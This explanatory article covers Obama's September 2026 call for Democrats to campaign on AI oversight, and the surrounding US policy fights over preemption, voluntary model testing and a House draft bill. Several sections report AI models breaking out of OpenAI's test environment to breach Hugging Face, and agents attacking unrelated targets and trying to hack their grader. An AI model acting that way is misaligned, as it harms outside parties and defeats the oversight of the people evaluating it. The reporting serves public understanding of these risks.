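# Obama's September 2026 call for Democrats to put AI oversight on their agenda

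## American AI politics in the summer of 2026

On 10 September 2026 former President Barack Obama urged the Democratic Party to campaign on artificial intelligence (AI) and to prepare a plan for overseeing it. Republicans then held the presidency, under Donald Trump, and majorities in the House of Representatives and the Senate. Democrats' first chance to win control of either chamber was the midterm elections of 3 November, when voters would fill all 435 House seats and about a third of the 100 Senate seats. Trump's term ran until January 2029 whatever the result.

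### What a House majority controls

A party needs 218 seats for a majority in the House. The members elect a Speaker, in practice the leader of the majority party, who largely decides which bills get a vote. Hakeem Jeffries of New York led the House Democrats, and Reuters reported that Obama addressed him as a Speaker in waiting (*Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says*, 2026).

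The majority also chairs the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for testimony or documents) without permission from the Senate or the president. Making law is much harder, because a bill that passes the House must also pass the Senate. A minority there can prolong debate through the filibuster, so most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber agree.

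A Democratic House could start questioning AI companies within weeks of taking office, but any AI law would need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. A House majority would also have some leverage through the budget, since most federal agencies cannot operate for long without spending bills that the House has approved.

### The tools of AI oversight

AI oversight means public control over how companies build and use AI. It covers several quite different tools, and politicians who call for "guardrails" often don't say which ones they mean.

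Testing means checking an AI system against a safety standard. Before a company offers a new model to customers, for example, a government laboratory might check whether the model can break into a practice computer network. Testing is independent when the testers do not work for the company that built the model. Most proposals apply testing only to frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

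Liability law determines who pays after something goes wrong. If an AI program broke into a hospital's records, a liability law could let the hospital recover its losses from the program's maker. That gives companies a reason to be careful even where no official has told them how.

Disclosure rules require companies to tell the public or the government what they know, such as by reporting a serious security incident to a federal agency within a few days.

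A data center moratorium is a temporary ban on building the warehouses of computers that run AI, as when a county refuses all permits for new data centers for a year. It is easy to confuse with an AI pause, which would halt the development of more capable AI. Many towns were already fighting data centers in 2026 over farmland, water and electricity bills, and someone can oppose a nearby data center without having any view on how capable AI should become.

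The last tool is congressional inquiry. For example, a House committee can summon a chief executive to testify under oath and demand the company's internal safety reports. An inquiry cannot by itself stop a company from doing anything, but it can uncover facts that support a later law or lawsuit. It is also the only tool on this list that a party can use when it controls only the House.

### Federal rules before the summer

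The United States had no general AI law. On the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the Trump administration described its policy as a race for "global dominance" in AI. State legislatures had begun to write their own rules, and the administration's main intervention before 2026 was an attempt to stop them.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI rules in court, according to the summary in AGORA, a research database of AI laws (*Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He also told officials to identify state laws that require ideological bias or force AI systems to alter truthful answers. He tied federal money, including a broadband funding program, to states' compliance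 with a planned national framework.

The aim was preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks state law. The planned federal standard was to be "minimally burdensome" and leave some areas to the states. A law firm's note, *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, lists these areas as child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, with room for other topics later. Child safety and data centers matter for electoral politics because they are among the AI issues closest to voters' daily lives.

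It is debatable how much Trump's executive order changed. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, which stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. But a legislature that expects a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money may well decide not to pass a statute. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI, which overstates its legal effect. They add that Congress had been "essentially unanimous" in defeating an earlier moratorium on state AI rules, so Trump was giving the industry by decree what elected members of both parties had refused it.

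Six months later the administration moved some way in the other direction. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security, which set up a voluntary process for the government to review the national security risks of advanced AI systems before their public release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). Companies that chose to take part would give officials up to 30 days to assess a frontier model (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order also covered defenses against AI-enabled hacking and the prosecution of cybercrime, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to work out how the reviews would run.

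### The July breach and the August framework

Before that deadline, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of its own models while testing their hacking abilities. The models left the closed environment in which OpenAI was running them, connected to the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers store and share code. Hugging Face reported a security incident in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

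One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased system that OpenAI called "even more capable". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part but wrote that it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. The political effect was larger, because politicians who worried about losing control of AI could now cite a real case, with a named victim, that the company responsible had acknowledged.

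Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met privately with members of Congress and White House officials in Washington. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, connected the visit with the approaching deadline. It reported that OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier figure, and that its rival Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple. Campaigners who want Democrats to fight the industry wrote the piece, and their charge that the companies were trying to write their own rules is an inference. The lobbying totals do show that both firms cared much more about federal policy than they had a year before.

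The administration finished its framework for the reviews on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it.

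Some details of the tests became public anyway. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests were to measure whether a frontier model could carry out cyberattacks, and that companies could decline to take part. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would cover the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The three spoke anonymously, and the account depends on their reliability. If the account is right, one reason for the exemption is that open models were less capable than the leading American ones, but it carries a risk because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

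Officials designed the framework's reviews to take place before a model reaches the public, but the July breach happened during a company's own testing, and one of the two models involved had not been released. A review timed to public release could show that a model is good at hacking, but it would do little about what the model does in the weeks or months before the review. The White House still had not released the framework's text on 10 September, the day Obama spoke, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had dealt with this problem.

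### A resignation and a call to slow down

By then, warnings were coming from inside the AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was the more cautious of the two. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, a report from AFP and Reuters. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and said that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

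Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss as a departing employee's grievance because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with it. Alignment science is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply is evidence of what well-placed researchers believed, though not of how likely the catastrophe is.

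On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the start of the summer, chiefly because AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which he said a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, attacked targets unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the system that graded them. He wrote that similar though milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with the same disposition could take over computers across the entire internet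 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors who sit alongside a bank's staff are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
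- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competing firms and would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would use the time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available. He argued that with current models to study, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

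Amodei's main competitors agreed the same day. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and said he would commit OpenAI to similar outside oversight. Anthropic had already raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in June, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to hold back voluntarily to let society catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace of development.

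Karpf (2026) questioned the offer in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepting that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asking why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that bound every rival would preserve its lead. Amodei's text gives this suspicion some support, since he promised that frontier developers would keep their "commercial advantage" under coordinated pacing. But he also asked for government action at every step, so the plan was not pure self-regulation. The September essay was vague about the law itself, which Amodei addressed in November with proposed principles for AI legislation.

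Trump was unpersuaded and told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", and that the country had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be guardrails but named none, according to the Associated Press's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). On 29 September, he signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" as the government's official term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The administration unveiled an accord with the industry the same day. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

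## What Obama said and how it was received

Obama made his remarks on Thursday, 10 September, at a private fundraiser in Manhattan, where Jeffries interviewed him. According to *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the event, Jeffries asked how Democrats in Congress should approach AI. In his answer, Obama moved from safety to children to jobs without defining any of them.

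### How a private answer became public

Obama's remarks became public through a partial transcript that his office gave The New York Times, which published its story on Sunday, 13 September. Reuters based its report on the Times story and got no immediate comment from Obama's office. The Associated Press quoted from a transcript that it said the office had released. Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) gave a longer summary of the Times story the same day.

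Obama's office gave a newspaper the transcript of the private event, presumably because it wanted people outside the room to read it. In late 2025, ABC News had similarly obtained excerpts of remarks that Obama made to House Democrats, according to The Pulse of NH's *Barack Obama tells House Democrats that party should focus on the midterms*. He told them to concentrate on winning back the House and suggested that the party could work through its ideological disputes afterwards.

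Because Obama's staff chose which part to release, the transcript is good evidence of what he wanted Democrats and the public to hear, but weaker evidence of everything he told Jeffries. He may have gone into more detail in the part his office held back, so any list of what he left out applies only to the published passages.

According to the Times, the remarks deserved to be taken seriously because the Democratic Party had no clear leader and many Democrats looked to Obama for guidance. He held no office and could not make candidates follow his advice, but a candidate who wanted to talk about AI could now cite the party's most recent two-term president.

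The three days between the event and the story also affected how people understood Obama's remarks. He spoke two days after Coxon's announcement and two days before Amodei's call for a slowdown. By the time the story appeared, Amodei's essay was the main AI news, and reporters linked the two. Amodei had not yet published his proposal when Obama spoke, though readers could easily conclude that Obama was endorsing it. Obama may have known something of Amodei's thinking, however. The Times reported that he had offered himself to AI executives as a sounding board and had talked with both Amodei and Altman, according to Сизов, who does not date the conversations.

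### Three requests

Obama wanted oversight because he thought AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous if the public did not get on top of it. He thought AI would be useful if the public did, and gave the example of faster drug development that could help cure diseases. He also said he was not a "doomer", a common label for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

News reports attribute three requests to him, each addressed to different people:

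- Democratic candidates should talk about AI and tell voters what they would do about it. Obama wanted them to have a plan for safety and a plan for "making sure our kids are not corrupted by this." He also wanted them to think concretely about job losses, including where the losses would fall and how the party would respond if many more people could not find full-time work.
- Once Jeffries was Speaker, Democrats should put together "a framework for a very public conversation" about AI.
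- Candidates for president in 2028 should make AI one of their central agendas and have "a very clear plan" for its safety and economic problems.

Obama's first request may not have been about the 2026 campaign, although the headlines suggest it was. The Associated Press reported that he wanted his party to make AI a campaign issue, citing his line beginning "I would talk about this". Raw Story printed that line directly after one beginning "Once you are speaker". If he said them in that order, he could have been describing what Democrats should tell the country in 2027, after they had won.

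Neither outlet quotes Obama giving an explicit instruction about the midterms, so the request to campaign on AI in 2026 is partly an interpretation of what he said. The Associated Press's reading is still reasonable, because "Here's our plan for safety" is how a candidate talks to voters, and the election was less than eight weeks away. If Democrats had waited until January to mention AI, they would also have had trouble claiming that voters had asked them to act.

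A second confusion was over who should make AI "central." Reuters applied the word to the 2028 presidential candidates. Сизов wrote that Obama wanted Democrats in general to make AI one of their central priorities, and did not mention 2028 in that sentence. This wording turns advice for a handful of presidential candidates with two years to prepare into advice for hundreds of congressional candidates with less than two months.

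This changes what would count as following his advice. Suppose a Democrat running for the House in October 2026 spent most of a speech on the cost of groceries and two minutes on a plan to protect children from chatbots. The candidate would have done what Obama asked in the longer version but not in the shorter one, because AI was far from the speech's main subject.

The second request is also more modest than it may sound, because Obama asked for a framework for a conversation, which is a way of organizing public discussion. In Washington a "framework" is usually a set of rules or the outline of a law, as with the administration's framework for testing models. A Speaker could arrange such a discussion without the Senate or the president, for example through televised hearings with testimony from company executives, parents and laid-off workers. The published passages don't mention hearings,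 but hearings would fit the request. The request's weakness is that a party could hold conversations for two years and never pass a law.

### What he left out

In the passages that Reuters, the Associated Press and Raw Story quoted, Obama named no bill, agency or safety standard. He did not say whether a "plan for safety" should rely on independent testing, liability, disclosure rules or some combination.

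That choice makes a large difference in practice, although a candidate could truthfully claim to have a safety plan either way. Requiring independent testing before release would put most of the burden on the few companies that build frontier models, and the government would have to find or hire people who can do the tests. Letting victims sue would leave enforcement to the courts after someone has been hurt, and smaller companies may be liable too.

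Obama was just as general about children and jobs. A plan to stop AI from corrupting children might restrict companion chatbots, sexual images or the use of AI for homework, each of which would need different rules. He asked the right questions about employment but proposed no retraining program, income support or tax changes.

In the quoted passages, Obama also took no position on federal preemption of state AI laws, a data center moratorium or an AI pause, all of which divided politicians at the time. Nor did he give advice there about campaign money, including whether candidates should accept the AI industry's help. According to Raw Story, the Times reported that AI companies and allied groups had flooded the year's elections with money and that this was a challenge for Democrats.

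Because Obama left these questions open, Democrats who disagreed about a pause or about data centers could all repeat what he had said. Endorsing one bill would have made the others harder to support. He may have had this in mind, or he may just have been giving a short answer to a broad question, but either way he left the difficult choices to Jeffries and the candidates.

### Obama's earlier views on AI

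Obama's interest in AI goes back to his presidency. In October 2016 his White House published a report called *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and in December it published another on automation and the economy. He recalled the first effort in a 2023 statement, reproduced in Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden’s Executive Order*. He said he had asked his chief science advisor to study the growing role AI could play in the country, and he described the result as a framework for thinking about technological change and adapting to it. This work studied AI, which is a much smaller step than regulating it, and it came six years before ChatGPT.

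Obama wrote the 2023 statement to welcome President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. An Obama aide told ABC News that Obama had helped Biden's team prepare the order and had met AI industry leaders, whom he pressed on national security, bias and discrimination, Good Morning America reported at the time. The aide had reason to make Obama's role look important, but the statement confirms that Obama supported the order.

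Obama praised the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from leading companies and the executive order that followed. He urged Congress to follow Biden's lead and look for opportunities to fund the work. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That gave anyone who wanted lasting rules a strong reason to ask for a law, since a president can revoke an earlier president's order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

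In November 2023 Obama discussed AI and employment on a podcast of The Verge, a technology news site. According to Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*, he said that if AI proved as powerful as its supporters expected, the country would have to think differently about jobs and the economy. The issues he raised included the length of the working week and the American practice of tying health insurance to employment. A concrete plan would have to cover health insurance. If AI eliminated a million jobs, many of the people who lost them would also lose their family's insurance, so paying for retraining would solve only part of their problem. On this point, Obama's 2023 comments were more specific than the passages his office released in 2026.

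The closest parallel to the fundraiser is an undated article on the Obama Foundation's website, *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*. It covers two conversations, a week apart, with participants in the foundation's leadership programs. One participant belonged to the 2025–2026 European group, so the conversations probably took place in that period.

Oyungoo Enkhbold, who runs a free online course about AI for people in Mongolia and Central Asia, asked Obama how democratic leaders could use AI without turning it against their own citizens. He answered that AI would be even more disruptive than social media. He said governments had helped pay for earlier technological revolutions, including the internet, whereas private companies controlled AI. He therefore wanted "some public regulatory structure" to steer the technology so that it would benefit more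 than a few wealthy corporations. He wanted this structure to prevent harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, and to push companies toward work people need, such as cancer research and better energy grids.

Obama's argument differs from the one about catastrophe that dominated September 2026. Someone could believe that AI will never escape human control and still agree with him that a few companies should not decide alone what it is for. Concern about catastrophe might lead to testing whether models can break into computer networks, while Obama's argument might lead to a tax that spreads the profits from AI. Neither policy would address the other concern.

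In the second conversation, Obama said he had not yet seen an effective regulatory framework. He asked people who work on AI to unite around a short list of issues: job displacement, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. These are policy topics, not rules, but safeguards for agents and watermarking are more specific than "a plan for safety".

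He then said that the most important task was to educate the public. He said people already suspected that AI would affect their jobs, worsen the problems of social media and change how their children learned, but "nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way." He had already been asking for a framework for a public conversation, which helps to explain the odd phrase he used with Jeffries, and he seems to have regarded such a framework as a condition for good regulation. He told the group that he wanted people to have the tools to ask those in power the right questions and hold them accountable.

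### The public statement of 14 September

The day after the Times story, Obama published a statement on social media that was more direct than his answer at the fundraiser and addressed to all of Washington. He asked for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" to address serious safety concerns, anticipate the effects on jobs and children, and spread AI's benefits widely. *Hmmm* (Welborn, 2026), a post on the conservative site Hot Air, reproduced the passage from a USA Today report. Obama also wanted the United States to lead in setting global safety standards.

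Obama was clearest about what he opposed, writing that "voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough," as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation*. The newspaper took this as criticism of Trump, whose administration had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models. His objection applies equally to any agreement the companies might reach among themselves, including the first industry steps in Amodei's proposal if governments never followed them with requirements.

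In 2023 Obama had praised the Biden administration for securing voluntary commitments, so his 2026 call was at least a change of emphasis. But the 2023 statement also welcomed an executive order and asked Congress to act, so he may always have seen the commitments as a first step. By September 2026 he also had three more years of results by which to judge the voluntary approach, including the July breach at Hugging Face.

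Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026) reported that Obama had followed AI for more than a decade and considered its potential impact "not overhyped". Its headline goes further than the quotations in Welborn's post and the Free Press Journal, where he asks for laws but does not mention slowing development. A law could require independent testing of every frontier model and still let companies build them as fast as they could pass the tests, whereas a slowdown would limit the pace even of models that passed. Obama did write that people "can't stuff AI back in a box" but can collectively decide how companies develop it and how people use it, which is compatible with a slowdown but is not a call for one.

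Beege Welborn, who posted the excerpt on Hot Air, added a one-line comment that AI was just the sort of thing Democrats would want to control. The description is fair, since Obama was asking for public control, but it is incomplete as an objection. Welborn gave no reason to think that AI needs less control than aircraft or medicines, and did not acknowledge that many people outside the Democratic Party, including Musk, were asking for the same thing that week.

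### Trump's reply

News organizations reported Obama's views alongside comments that Trump made in Ireland on 13 September. Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Amodei's essay from the day before had prompted the question, and Trump does not mention Obama in the remarks that the Associated Press quoted.

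Trump argued for staying ahead of China and added that winning the race would help address the risks. This argument has some merit. If American rules delayed American companies by a year and Chinese companies kept working, the most capable models might come from a country where American voters and courts have no influence. Amodei took this problem seriously enough to include an agreement with authoritarian governments in his plan.

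But the argument is about speed, and much of what Obama asked for would not slow anyone down. Congress can restrict chatbots for children or extend unemployment insurance without delaying a company's next model. A safety plan might delay some releases, depending on what it required, and Obama's vagueness on that point left room for Trump's objection. The argument also fails for accidents that begin inside a leading American company. OpenAI was ahead of its Chinese competitors in July, and its models still broke into Hugging Face.

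His dismissal of the warnings as the work of "negative forces" was weaker. The most prominent people giving warnings that weekend were Amodei, Altman and Musk, who ran three of the companies that Trump was counting on to beat China. They may have been wrong or had commercial motives, but it is hard to see why they would want their own industry to fail. Obama's concerns were also partly conditional. He asked what Democrats would do if AI displaced many workers, and a government can reasonably prepare for that without being sure it will happen.

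Trump's position hardened within days. He called the warnings a "HOAX" and described himself as the only control that AI needed, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, Associated Press, 18 September 2026). These statements are hard to reconcile with his June order on security reviews of advanced models.

Obama's advice became more useful to Democrats when the president called the danger of AI a hoax. If both parties say they favor guardrails, voters have little reason to choose between them on AI. The president's position gave Democratic candidates a simple contrast to draw, even if they had no detailed plan of their own. Colvin reported that Democratic lawmakers and candidates were making speeches and proposing legislation because they sensed a political opening.

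### Criticism from the left and the missing plan

Some of Obama's allies thought the party needed to go further. In a New Republic column of 15 September, *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, Greg Sargent (2026) argued that most Democrats had more or less the right position on AI but that their arguments were "way too narrow" to convey what was at stake.

He was criticizing the party, but the criticism also fits parts of Obama's answer. Children and jobs are familiar campaign subjects, and a Democrat could have said almost the same thing about social media or trade with China. Obama called AI potentially dangerous without describing the danger. In the quoted passages, he neither accepted nor disputed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, though he distanced himself somewhat from such predictions by saying he was not a doomer.

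Sargent's criticism fits the statement of 14 September less well. Obama wrote there of a "potential catastrophe" that would depend on people's choices. His concern about a fast-moving technology "in private hands" was also broad, since it raises the question of who should have power over the economy and public life.

Obama could also have defended starting with children and jobs. In the conversations that the Obama Foundation published, he warned that advocates lose potential support "by sounding like we're talking down to people", and he wanted to begin with worries that the public already had. A parent who has watched a child talk to a chatbot for hours already understands that problem, but most voters have never thought about an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The risk, as Sargent identified, is that a party that campaigns only on chatbots and layoffs may win a majority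 with no mandate, and perhaps no wish, to deal with the larger danger.

A simpler complaint is that Obama told others to have a plan but did not offer one. Judging by the published text, this is correct. He did not answer the complaint in his 14 September statement, where he also asked others for concrete proposals. He was better placed than most politicians to make some, because he had helped prepare Biden's order and had talked with the heads of two leading AI companies.

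It is less clear that Obama should have offered a detailed plan. Jeffries and his members would have had to defend it in Congress, find the votes for it and answer for its costs. A detailed proposal from Obama might also have turned the discussion into an argument about him, and Republicans open to AI rules would have found it harder to support something with his name on it. Still, the lack of detail made his advice very easy to follow. A candidate could put a paragraph headed "Our plan for AI safety" on a website and claim to have done what he asked. He set a higher standard only for the 2028 presidential candidates, saying their plan should be "very clear", but he did not say what it should contain.

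Jeffries endorsed the message at once. According to Сизов, he said in a statement to the Times that Obama was right about the need for decisive action on AI, and he accused Republicans of abandoning their responsibility to govern. He also called for urgent action in a television interview the same day (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Obama had advised him to organize a public conversation once he was Speaker, but Jeffries was now asking for action before the election, while Republicans still decided which bills reached the House floor.

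## House Democrats from policy commission to demand for votes

House Democrats had been working on AI policy for nine months when Obama spoke to Jeffries. They had a commission on the subject, and they had quarreled publicly over a bill that a few of them had negotiated with Republicans. But they had no common plan that a candidate could take to voters.

### The commission and its critics

Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December 2025 in a press release posted on Rep. Zoe Lofgren's website, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). He named Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Lieu was also vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined them because they were the senior Democrats on the House science committee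 and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively, which handle most AI bills.

The commission was to meet throughout 2026 and develop expertise with the technology industry, other interested groups and the relevant committees. Jeffries did not ask it for a bill or give it a deadline. Lofgren said members of Congress needed to educate themselves so they could have informed debates, and Gottheimer said much the same. Foushee went furthest, promising "clear, enforceable rules of the road".

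Jeffries began by praising the industry's "brilliance and ingenuity" and said it was important for American companies to thrive. He then said Congress had to consider how to stop "bad actors" from exploiting AI. That phrase suggests a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a scam. It leaves out the possibility that the company behind the chatbot is taking too much risk, though Jeffries would be talking about the companies nine months later.

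On 8 January 2026, the Revolving Door Project (2026), which campaigns against corporate influence in government, and 11 other advocacy groups objected to Jeffries's choice of leaders. They wrote to him that the appointments would undermine Democrats' ability to champion AI regulation in the midterms, and asked him to appoint members with records of siding with consumers and workers.

The groups criticized four leaders. They wrote that Lofgren had sided with Google against AI safety legislation in California and that Lieu had warned publicly against regulating AI too quickly. Gottheimer had worked for Microsoft, reportedly owned millions of dollars of its stock, and had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the rules on banks' use of AI. Foushee had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly "Innovation Agenda" for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House members.

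Some of this is guilt by association, since a politician can own shares in a company and still vote to regulate it. The groups' best evidence was a policy statement by Gottheimer, who had said that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs." He said this in the same week that Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws, and the groups feared that Democrats would help the administration get preemption through Congress, since it could not impose it by executive order.

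In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), Lieu did not try to rebut the charge about the industry. He said the commission wanted to get a federal standard through Congress, and that he was asking the White House and technology companies whether they would rather have rules "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. Lieu was using the industry's own argument for a national law as a threat. Foushee said the commission would make sure every American shared in the benefits of AI, and pointed to her work on civil rights and antitrust.

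Democrats also disagreed about election strategy. Some wanted to run against technology billionaires and data centers, an approach that had worked for the party's candidates for governor in New Jersey and Virginia in 2025. Others worried about losing the party's remaining support in Silicon Valley. A House Democratic staffer told Axios anonymously that simply condemning data centers might help politically but could make the party look as "myopic and one-sided" as the Republicans.

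The commission held its first meeting with Jeffries that week. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026) described the meeting as a sign that Democrats were preparing to do more on AI before the midterms. In April Lieu introduced a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) presents it as a package of more than 20 proposals, many based on the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force that the two men had led in the previous Congress. The bill covered technical standards, research and the government's use of AI. It was not the commission's plan, but it showed that Lieu was willing to write AI legislation with Obernolte, which makes what happened five weeks later more surprising.

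### The June draft

On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sponsors release discussion drafts for comment before they formally introduce a bill. Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California joined the release, as did Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana.

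The main duties would have fallen on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each company would have had to:

- publish a framework explaining how it judged whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage;
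- explain in the same framework how it kept its unpublished model weights (a model's trained parameters) secure and how it managed the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model would get around human oversight;
- hire an outside auditor, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to check its compliance twice a year and send the results to CAISI;
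- report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours.

A company that broke the safety requirements could have owed up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, and set up a federal research center on AI's effects on workers.

The provision on internal use now looks farsighted because the July breach began during OpenAI's own tests. But the draft gave the government little power to act on what auditors found. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* pointed out that the draft relied entirely on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. An auditor who found that a model could help someone attack a power grid would have told CAISI, but the company could still have sold the model.

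In return for these duties, the companies would have got three years of preemption, during which no state could have enforced a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office reported by Roll Call, California would have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking. Safety laws for frontier models in California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

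The line between development and use is hard to draw. Suppose a state prohibits companies from offering children a chatbot that has sexual conversations. A company could argue that it can comply only by training the model differently, and that the state is therefore regulating development. Opponents expected arguments like this and thought the preemption would reach much further than its sponsors said.

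### The commission rejects it

Co-chairs Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer opposed the draft on the day of its release. In Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they wrote that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the organizations they had consulted agreed that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." This language was harsh, given that the sponsors had published the draft to start a dialogue, and the co-chairs did not name any provision they wanted to change.

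A few days later, Lieu told Roll Call (*Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026) that he agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but that "in Congress, you have to build a consensus" among members and outside organizations. The draft lacked that consensus. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, opposed its preemption of state laws, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. Lieu also said that the co-chairs spoke only for the commission and not for the party's leaders, though he was one of those leaders as caucus vice chair.

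He promised in the same interview that the commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year, for use "when Democrats are in control next year". This timetable made sense for governing, but the party's official AI plan was due after the midterms, too late for any candidate to run on.

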